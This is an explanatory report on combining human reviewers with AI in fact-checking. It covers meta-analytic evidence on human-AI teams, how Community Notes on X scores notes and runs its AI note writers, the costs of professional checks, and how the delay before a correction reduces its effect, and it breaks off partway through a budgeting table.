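The broadest evidence on teams of people and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered fields ranging from medicine to image recognition, and each measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together.

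The researchers measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Teams of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, teams also did worse on tasks that involved choosing from a set of options, as a reviewer does with a verdict (g = −0.27). They did better at creating content (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance.

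On average, people and AI working together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages can't predict how a particular newsroom will do.

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
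|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews, so a team could have done well on both tasks. Together, they came close to that maximum on the birds but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

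This supports giving people the claims they can judge better than software. A reviewer who can phone the county will often judge a claim about Millford's bridge more accurately than the software. For a claim that repeats a well-documented falsehood, the software may already be more accurate, and a hurried reviewer who overrules it could make the verdict worse. Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the software probably has the advantage more often now. An operator needs to measure people and software separately on each kind of claim to find out which is better.

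### Ways to reduce over-reliance

A common suggestion is that reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's. Si and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before relying on an AI can reduce over-reliance, though the study wasn't about fact-checking. In the second search experiment by Aslett and colleagues, however, people recorded a judgement first and many still changed a right answer to a wrong one. They were responding to search results rather than a model's verdict, but recording an answer first evidently doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. It does at least let the operator count how often machine help fixes a mistake and how often it causes one.

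In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. By the same calculation as before, two-sided explanations are better only if the model is right on fewer than 60% of claims. They may therefore suit the first hour of an event better than routine claims.

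Showing reviewers the passages without a verdict offers similar protection. People were right 54% of the time on the claims that the model got wrong, but they took two and a half times as long as with an explanation. When they saw both the passages and the explanation, their accuracy on those claims was 43%, though the difference could be due to chance. A link to the source may not protect reviewers who read the model's conclusion first.

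In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well teams did. This fits the fact-checkers' complaint that they could not tell what a bare percentage meant. A note about missing evidence might work better, but the analysis did not cover such notes separately.

Another option is to divide the work in advance. The software could look for earlier copies of a photograph, for example, while a person contacts witnesses, so that neither has to judge the other's verdict. Only three of the 106 experiments divided tasks this way. Their average g was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea is promising but barely tested.

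Many newsrooms already use a second reviewer. Some fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues struggled to explain how they reached a verdict and mentioned gut feeling or instinct. One interviewee from Poland saw agreement among colleagues as protection against bias. Allen and colleagues also advise against relying on a single fact-checker.

A second opinion gives less protection if both reviewers read the same machine draft. Assuming reviewers judge independently, the error rates in Si and colleagues' experiment imply that two people who both read a wrong explanation would both be wrong about 42% of the time. If the second person saw only the passages, the figure would fall to 30%. For a high-stakes claim, the second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the draft and the first reviewer's verdict.

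## Machine-written notes approved by volunteers on X

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is the largest documented system in which software drafts checks and people approve them. Volunteers and AI programs can both write notes, which usually cite sources, but only volunteers can rate them. A note gets "helpful" status and appears publicly below a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Raters can also reject a note as "not helpful". Notes with neither status stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings".

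The system started in January 2021 and admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software, so outside researchers can study it closely.

### How ratings decide whether a note appears

X scores notes with a method called matrix factorisation, which predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall average is μ, and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and X estimates both from patterns of agreement. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative values of fᵤ correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint.

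*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for helpful status: iₙ must be at least 0.40, and fₙ must be between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose 12 people rate two notes, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for each person. Eight of them have an fᵤ of 0.5, and four have an fᵤ of −0.5. Each note gets nine "helpful" ratings and three "not helpful" ones.

| Note | "Helpful" from the larger group | "Helpful" from the smaller group | iₙ | fₙ |
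|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 0.325 | 0.75 |

A simple vote would treat the notes the same. Here, iₙ is the average of the two groups' mean ratings, minus 0.3. In the model, viewpoint accounts for much of note B's support, so B fails both conditions.

### Why few ratings hold a note back

Note A would not appear yet either, because the example leaves out a penalty that pulls iₙ towards zero. The penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that show no support beyond the baseline. If a note has k real ratings, and they exceed what the model expects from the raters' generosity and viewpoints by r̄ on average, then

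iₙ = r̄ × k/(k + 8.97)

With 12 ratings, note A's score falls from 0.45 to 0.26. It would need 72 ratings with the same r̄ to reach 0.40. To reach that score, a note with an r̄ of 0.50 needs 36 ratings, one with 0.60 needs 18, and one that all raters in the example called helpful (0.70) needs 12.

The penalty stops a few friends from publishing a note on their own, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the score. About a third of them would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

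Under this formula, a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note is just above 0.40 and a generous rater, whose baseline is 0.65, calls it helpful. That rating is only 0.35 above the rater's baseline, so it lowers the average and the note may lose its status. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so these calculations apply only to the main route.

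Many notes get too few ratings to earn helpful status. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) found that 17% of English notes and 15% of Spanish notes from early 2025 had no ratings. Of the notes still waiting for a decision in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for helpful status.

### How the main AI writer works

That last figure comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026), which describes the AI side of the system in detail. Its authors all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the system, so they are reporting on their own product. The software they describe is public.

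Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. The AI writer must first write 50 test notes, and at least 95% must have working links. It then receives posts through four feeds. Users add posts to these feeds by requesting a note or through other signals, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. A post enters the widest feed first and reaches the narrower ones as more people ask.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post on entry | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
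|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

New writers start with the small feed. To use the widest feed, a writer must have at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones over the past 90 days. Even in that feed, the median post is three hours old when it appears, although a tenth appear within nine minutes of being posted.

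The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, which uses the same feeds as everyone else's. It works in four stages:

1. A model predicts whether a post will get a helpful note, using its text, author and engagement. It drops posts that too few people are likely to see.
2. Two versions of Grok search the web and X. Each can write up to three drafts or decline, and another model picks the best draft from each.
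3. Filters reject drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. One compares the draft with recent successes and failures. Another checks screenshots of the sources, so a note that calls a video old must link to the same video in its original context.
4. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the widest feed, and the first stage kept 116,649 of them. The writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. Notes on 946 posts received helpful status.

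If the writer processed a post within 45 minutes of publication without submitting a note, it may try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. This is useful for breaking claims. Deleting a note after three ratings seems riskier for these claims, because the first three raters may not know what happened either.

The number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

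hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes counted

If 16 of a writer's 100 notes are rated helpful, four are rated not helpful and 80 are undecided, its hit rate is 12% and it can normally submit 110 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject at least eight of the writer's last ten notes that received a decision, its limit falls to two a day.

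In June the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that gained helpful status, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Early deletion partly explains the low share of ratings, since a deleted note receives no more of them.

### Why studies disagree about success rates

Studies by outside researchers conflict on whether AI notes do better than human ones. Purnell (2026) analysed 423,915 notes in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report for the R Street Institute in which the US policy organisation also argues against European-style moderation rules. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) used AI and human notes as a baseline for studying a newer kind of note in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

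| Study | Notes compared | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Notes from about February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts their AI writer chose, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Human notes did twice as well in Li and Bakker's sample as in Purnell's. The most likely reason is the choice of posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already asked about, while people can write on anything, including posts hardly anyone sees. Much of the AI writers' lead in Purnell's figures may therefore come from working on more promising posts.

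The "human" total also includes automated accounts that do not use the official AI programme. One of these wrote over 50,000 warnings about deceptive websites in a year, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

Li and Bakker's raw figures have the opposite bias. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Because of the penalty, a note with an r̄ of 0.50 and 51 ratings scores 0.43 and passes, while an equally good one with 22 ratings scores 0.36 and fails. About half of the AI notes were also on posts where no person had written one, and those posts may have been less visible.

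To avoid this problem, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. Raters near the political centre were about ten percentage points more favourable to the AI notes. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. So raters seem to like AI notes slightly more, but the difference is much smaller than Purnell's rates suggest.

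Purnell also reports that, among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. But only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict, and these figures exclude notes on which raters never agreed. Purnell applies the AI writers' success rates to 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings and projects 6,193 additional helpful notes if people rated them all. That is probably too high, because raters would not agree on some of those notes.

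The Community Writer's success rate in June was lower than any of the AI rates in the table. Depending on the feed, it produced a helpful note for 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts where it submitted notes. About 60% of those posts came from the two widest feeds, where fewer users had asked for a note.

Success also varies between AI writers. In Purnell's data, the seven busiest all had success rates above 86% among notes with a verdict, but two less active ones had rates of 32% and 46%. Li and Bakker report results only for their own writer and cite Gong and Wu (2026) for a description of the others. Li, Bakker, De and one of De's co-authors have written earlier papers with Community Notes staff, so their work is not entirely separate from the operator's.

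### Letting people improve an AI draft

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which give volunteers a larger role. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate it and suggest changes in their own words, and Grok may then write a new version. This process could suit breaking claims, since a witness or local resident could supply a fact Grok's search missed.

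De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. Feedback made the notes better. The last and best versions both scored higher on average than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged the main claim were among those linked to the largest gains. Grok used 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

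Yet only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes gained helpful status. The figure may count every version separately, but even then, no more than about 3% of the posts could have received a helpful Collaborative Note. Decisions on Collaborative Notes also took longer than decisions on other notes.

Too few people rated Collaborative Notes. The median one had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. X treats each version as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. An update that corrects a breaking story can therefore reduce the note's chances of appearing. De and colleagues suggest carrying forward some of the information from earlier ratings and notifying earlier raters about new versions.

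Comparing the machine-written notes with other notes may be unfair, because the machine-written notes could be on harder posts. Nobody had proposed any other note for 76.5% of those posts.

### How long a note takes to appear

People interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) valued community checking for drawing attention to new claims but complained that notes appear slowly. Published estimates of the delay range from hours to weeks, mostly because they measure different things. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a much longer delay than de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) measured for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*.

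| Delay | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 hours for AI notes, 6.3 for human notes (median) | Someone submits the note | The note is first rated helpful or not helpful | Purnell |
| More than 15 hours (median) | The post appears | A helpful note appears | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| 65.7 hours (average) | The post appears | The note appears | *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* |
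| 14 days (average) | Someone submits the note | X publishes it "in a definite way" | DDIA |

Purnell's figure doesn't include the time before anyone writes a note. A writer limited to the small feed typically receives a post after about ten hours, so a six-hour wait for ratings brings the total to about 16 hours. With the widest feed, the total is about nine. These totals are rough because medians don't add exactly. If the process took nine hours, a note on the 8:10 post about Millford's bridge would appear around five in the afternoon, nearly eight hours after the county had settled the question.

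Average times are longer than median times because a few notes take days. In Purnell's data, the median was about six hours and the average was over 20 hours.

DDIA's 14-day average probably measures the time until a note's publication became final, although DDIA describes it as the time a note takes to go live. A note's status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note's creation, and an average of two weeks to first appearance would be very hard to reconcile with the other estimates.

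Feed access also explains why studies disagree about whether AI is faster. Li and Bakker's writer received posts only after enough users had flagged them, and it usually submitted its note second. The Community Writer can use the widest feed, and it submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where someone else also wrote one. Purnell found no clear difference in speed because he started timing only once a note existed.

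Delays during crises have varied widely. ProPublica and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found that the median delay fell to just over five hours on posts about the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, visible notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, and only 10% of the widely shared false claims that de la Fuente and colleagues sampled received one.

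### Whether "helpful" means accurate

Miller and colleagues cite a study that found that 97% of published notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But those subjects have authoritative sources that anyone can look up, so the result may not carry over to a story that is an hour old.

The studies of AI notes mostly measure approval. When raters were critical, they marked 24.0% of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 22.6% of the human notes as incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%) and credited them with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%). The extra approval is therefore little evidence that AI notes are more accurate. The Community Writer's models also train on past ratings, which rewards notes that people approve of.

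A note can also be true but unhelpful. Raters found the AI notes unnecessary at a higher rate (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Raters stop many errors. CJR found an AI note correcting a claim about an event in September 2025 that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and volunteers kept it from appearing. But thousands of contributors can see and share a note before it is approved, so some are likely to leak. In October 2025, an AI writer wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never gained helpful status, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post.

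Accurate notes can fail too. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. The full update gave Pratt 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

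Volunteers and AI writers proposed 60 notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, but none of the 60 appeared on the posts. They had plenty of ratings, but the raters could not agree. Grok's first Collaborative Note on the original viral post confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking whether the claim was true, and later versions corrected this.

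More raters would not necessarily have helped in this case. "Needs more ratings" therefore covers two problems that operators must handle differently. A note with four ratings needs to be shown to more people, while a deadlocked note on a claim that official records can settle needs someone with the authority to decide, a role Community Notes deliberately leaves out.

Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. CJR reports that one accurate note gained helpful status about three hours after the post it corrected. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status after about a day.

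### Half the visible notes from a few accounts

In November 2025, CJR estimated that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator. The Community Writer alone reached 52% in June. It runs several accounts, so there are fewer independent operators than accounts.

The company that runs the platform therefore also writes most of the corrections people see there, though volunteers still decide which ones appear. If its models share a gap in their knowledge, such as outdated information about who holds an office, the same mistake could appear in many drafts. A user who asks Grok about a post can also help queue that post for another version of Grok, which may make the same error. Raters would need to catch it without an independent draft to compare.

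A small group of contributors also writes most of the human notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* found that the most active 10% of contributors wrote 58% of all notes. But these contributors are different people, so they are less likely than AI writers to make identical mistakes.

AI writers do not seem to have driven out human writers so far. Purnell found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. Each kind of writer also reaches posts that the other misses. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no proposed note from a person, and 30% had none from an AI writer.

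### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a way to publish more notes without finding more raters. It compares the ratings on a new note with those that earlier notes had when X published them. The comparison uses eight numbers, four for each side of the political divide:

- the strength of support
- the strength of opposition
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people with more extreme viewpoints

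A note appears if it is at least as strong on all eight numbers as five notes that X has already published, and no rejected note is at least as strong as it on all eight. It must also have a minimum amount of support and still pass if one more person strongly opposes it. The subject doesn't matter, so an old note about a celebrity can serve as a precedent for one about a flood. Unlike the current formula, the rule never penalises a note for an extra supportive rating.

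Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, compared with the 91,670 that X published, and 69,074 notes were in both sets. The rule would have published those shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Adding it to X's system would have raised the number of published notes by 39%.

X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen contributors, and their ratings give a fairer measure of quality. These contributors gave favourable ratings 85.8% of the time to notes that only the new rule would publish, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The notes that the new rule would add are therefore somewhat weaker than X's average published note, but about as good as the borderline ones that X already publishes.

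The rule also changes how people could manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's simulations, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%. That would be dangerous during a breaking event, when a false note could do harm before anyone removed it. About a third of the notes published early under the rule no longer met its standard when their status locked, so X would need to keep checking them.

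The test used past data, so it can't show how people would have rated notes that appeared sooner. A looser version of X's own second model also found additional notes, and raters liked them slightly more than those the new rule found. Saving 0.9 hours is useful for time-sensitive claims, but most of the delay remains. The rule also needs the equivalent of about eight typical supportive ratings, so it can't help a note that almost nobody has seen.

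### Breaking and local posts

Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on rapidly evolving topics and on those that need "nuanced awareness". Li and Bakker also expect people to be better at new situations, niche subjects and fast-changing events. This is plausible, but neither team measured success on breaking events separately. The closest evidence is that Li and Bakker's AI notes had the clearest advantage on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources already exist, and little or no advantage on AI-generated content.

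There is even less evidence on local claims. None of these studies gives separate results for posts about one town or district, and the Los Angeles rumour had a national audience. The design suggests that the system will work badly for small places. Few people will request a note, the Community Writer's first stage drops posts with little visibility, and a note still needs about ten ratings. If one viewer in a thousand rated a note (an invented figure), a post would need 10,000 views to reach ten ratings, and Millford has only 8,000 residents.

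Language adds another barrier, because the filters for Collaborative Notes reject drafts that are not in English.

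## What hybrid checking costs and how long it takes

Community Notes gets its ratings for free, but most fact-checking organisations have to pay their reviewers, and few publish the cost of a single check. Dividing an organisation's audited spending by the number of checks it produces gives an upper limit on that cost, because the spending also covers other work.

### What a professional check costs

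According to Full Fact's *Report of the Trustees and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), the charity spent £2.83 million in 2024, had 43 employees on average and published over 1,000 fact checks. A check therefore cost at most about £2,830 on average. The accounts do not give a separate cost for fact-checking, but the real figure must be much lower because the budget also covered fundraising, campaigns for changes in the law, and AI tools that 45 fact-checking organisations used.

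Full Fact's staff cost £2.46 million, or about £57,000 each. The newsletter News Machines counts 15 full-time journalists, who typically write checks of 1,000 words. If these journalists cost the average amount, their work came to about £860 per check in 2024. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* lists 643 fact checks and 196 explainers and blog posts. With the same staff costs, the journalists' work would come to about £1,330 per check, or £1,020 per item if the explainers and blog posts are included, though the charity may have counted its output differently in the two years.

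At 220 working days a year, these numbers work out to three to five days of a journalist's time per check. The Faktisk adviser gave a range of half an hour to three days. Full Fact's journalists have other duties, such as asking politicians and newspapers for corrections, so the figure for their time per check is also an upper limit.

Facebook paid Full Fact $171,800 for 96 checks in the first half of 2019, or about $1,790 each (Poynter, 2019). A BBC report on MyJoyOnline put the usual US fee at around $800 per article and the fee in the developing world at about a quarter of that, typically with a limit of 40 paid articles a month per organisation. The work may have cost the fact-checkers more or less than these fees.

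No local newsroom seems to have published a cost per claim. The closest figure comes from Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom that typically spends eight to 12 hours verifying one of its own stories before publication. A story about abuse in the Catholic Church took about 20 hours over three days. These figures are for line-by-line checks of long articles, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking a single local rumour.

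### How long people and machines take

Full Fact says on its *Frequently asked questions* page that a check takes "hours, days or weeks". People can work much faster when the evidence is already online. For *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), researchers observed 22 people checking claims in data-driven articles with AI tools. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and produced six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. The participants were amateurs, and their verdicts were not publishable checks.

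Software is faster still. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that checks a claim in 8 to 17 seconds. It takes longer when a search returns a lot of evidence, so a new local claim with hardly any search results might get one of the quickest answers.

There seems to be no measured price per claim for a current system. This rough estimate assumes that the software reads 100 pages per claim, the most that the system by Altoe and colleagues could use, and that each page has 1,500 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge). At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, reading the pages once would cost 30 cents. Reading them ten times would cost $3, as much as nine minutes of work by a reviewer paid $20 an hour.

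No one seems to have published the hours that volunteers spend on Community Notes. Full Fact's accounts also leave out general volunteer time, in line with charity accounting rules. For X, De and colleagues found a median of 23 raters per human-written note. If each rating takes 36 seconds, as in the crowd experiment by Allen and colleagues, raters spend about 14 minutes on each note. Only 9% of human-written notes gained helpful status, so a rough estimate is that volunteers spend two and a half hours rating for every note that appears, plus the time they spend writing.

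### The cost of checking the machine's work

A draft that takes seconds to produce may still take a long time to check. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes QRAFT, a system that drafts whole fact-checking articles, and reports that experts said a complete draft did not save them much time because they would have to verify every argument against the cited evidence. They did find it useful for ideas about structure. Newer models write better drafts, but a careful reviewer still has to check them against the sources.

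*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a mathematical model of this work. Let q be the probability that a draft contains a defect, and κ the average number of minutes a person needs to find one. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above

q† = κ/(c − R)

and the checking time that minimises the total cost is then

V = κ ln(q/q†)

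In the paper's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. If 8% of drafts are defective, the reviewer should spend about 11 minutes on each draft, and about 0.85% of drafts will still go out with a defect.

If the reviewer trusts the software too much and believes that only 4% of drafts are defective, the reviewer will stop after about eight minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect will double to 1.7%. This saves about 3.5 minutes per draft during review but adds an average of 5.1 minutes later. A manager who measured only the length of reviews would think the work had become more efficient.

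Fresh and local claims have a higher κ because finding a mistake may take several phone calls. If κ is 60 minutes and the other values stay the same, q† rises to about 10%, and a draft with an 8% chance of a defect is no longer worth checking. Checking it becomes worthwhile again if the harm from a missed defect is valued at more than 760 minutes. A wrong verdict on Millford's boil-water notice would easily do that much harm, but a wrong verdict on many rumours would not.

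### Less money since 2025

Fact-checkers have had less money for this work since early 2025, when Meta announced the end of its US programme. At the time, nearly 160 projects worldwide, about a third of all those active, took part in Meta's programme, according to the Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The end of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, also reduced spending on media in many countries.

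In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, revenue fell in 2025 at 45.3% of organisations, and 38.3% cut full-time staff, up from 14.9% the year before. The average share of their revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% to 34.3%, and the share from TikTok fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Only 22.6% described their own finances as sustainable, while 67.2% described them as vulnerable and 8.8% as in crisis. The survey probably understates the damage because organisations that had closed could not answer it.

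Most fact-checking organizations have little room for further cuts. About three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 14.2% had no more than $20,000. A $20,000 budget would pay for about 17 checks at Full Fact's estimate of £860 each, assuming a pound is worth $1.35. More than half of the organizations got at least half their revenue from a single source.

Few projects have closed so far. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) reports that the number of active projects is only 27 below the 2024 peak. Many organisations seem to have continued with fewer people and a narrower range of subjects. The share that checked claims about climate science, for example, fell from 75.2% to 55.5%. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* describes fact-checkers turning to AI to work faster and on a larger scale, but 48.9% of the organisations surveyed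 said high costs were an obstacle to using it.

Full Fact lost a different funder when Google ended support worth more than £1 million in 2024, over a third of the charity's income, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*. But total income rose from £2.92 million in 2024 to £3.05 million in 2025, according to Full Fact's *Funding* page. The page's 2025 list still includes about £360,000 from Google and a fund it supports, so the loss may not appear in full until the 2026 accounts.

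Total income also overstates how much an organisation can spend on an emergency. About 43% of Full Fact's income in 2024 was for specific purposes. A grant for health fact-checking or software can't simply pay for extra reviewers during a flood.

### What a delay costs

A late correction costs as much to produce as an early one but prevents much less sharing. The best evidence comes from two studies of Community Notes.

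Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had a proposed note but never a visible one, and whose engagement had followed the same course until the note appeared. A visible note reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5% over the next 48 hours. But measured from the time of posting, notes reduced total reposts by only 11.6% and total views by 5.5%.

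The two sets of figures fit together because a note can affect only what happens after it appears:

total reduction = share still to come × reduction in that share

For reposts, 11.6% divided by 46.1% is about 25%, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. Suppose a false post about Millford would get 1,000 reposts without a correction, and a correction appears after 900 of them. If the correction halves the remaining 100, the post still gets 950 reposts, a reduction of only 5%.

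Views fall even less because people can see a post without anyone reposting it. About 59% of views came before the note appeared, and the note prevented only about one in seven of the rest. The average post had 2.73 million views with a note and would have had 2.89 million without one.

The table shows how the effect on reposts varied with the speed of the note. The last column follows from the formula.

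| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2%* | 0.1%* | 2% |

\* Could be due to chance.

Across the first three groups, the reduction in later reposts changes fairly little, and slower notes prevent fewer reposts mostly because fewer are left to prevent. Notes in the fastest group prevented an average of 673 reposts each, and those in the slowest group prevented two. If a professional check costing £860 had the same effects, each prevented repost would cost about £1.30 in the fastest group and £430 in the slowest. Speed may not explain the whole gap, because posts that get a note quickly may differ in other ways.

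*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 English posts from October 2022 to June 2024, matching posts that had a visible note with similar posts that did not. Notes reduced reposts made after they appeared by 62.0%, but reduced a post's total reposts over 36 hours by only 15.3% on average. Half of the reposts came within about six hours, and only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by then.

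The effect also grew over time. Notes reduced reposts by 38.6% in the first hour and 68.2% in the twelfth. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after the post, total reposts fell by 53.1%. If the notes appeared more than 24 hours after the post, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

A late note may still be worth publishing. Chuai and colleagues found that posts with a visible note had about twice the odds of being deleted. A note also leaves a record for anyone who finds the post later, and software can match the note to new copies of the post.

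Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both ran placebo tests that support their conclusions. Both measured what people did with posts, not what people believed. They also cover a period before X admitted AI note writers, although notes on X still usually take many hours to appear. Professional checks can be slower. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterms in which the median check came four days after a false story first appeared.

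The results may not apply to small places. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes sometimes slightly increased the spread of posts with few reposts, probably by drawing attention to them. If 12 people in Millford have shared a rumour, replying in the group where it started may be better than publishing a prominent article.

### A budget for a flood day

This example uses invented figures to show how an organisation might divide its work between reviewers and a machine. The organisation has three reviewers who each spend 30 minutes on a claim, so together they can check 48 in an eight-hour day. It receives 60 claims on an ordinary day and 300 a day during a flood. Reviewers are wrong on 3% of claims and the machine on 8%. The machine assigns high confidence to half of the claims, and it is wrong on 4% of those and 12% of the rest.

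Even on an ordinary day, the reviewers fall 12 claims short. Checking all 300 flood claims in one day would take 19 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. The organisation could instead use its three reviewers in one of these ways:

- **Order of arrival:** Reviewers check the first 48 claims, and the rest get no answer.
- **Machine with audit:** The machine answers everything at once. Reviewers then check a random 48 of its verdicts and replace any they disagree with.
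- **Most harmful first:** Reviewers check the 48 most harmful claims. The machine answers the others if it is confident and labels them "not yet verified" if it isn't.

The table shows the position at the end of the day.

| Plan | Wrong verdicts, ordinary day | Claims without a verdict, ordinary day | Wrong verdicts, flood | Claims without a verdict, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 1.4 | 12 | 1.4 | 252 |
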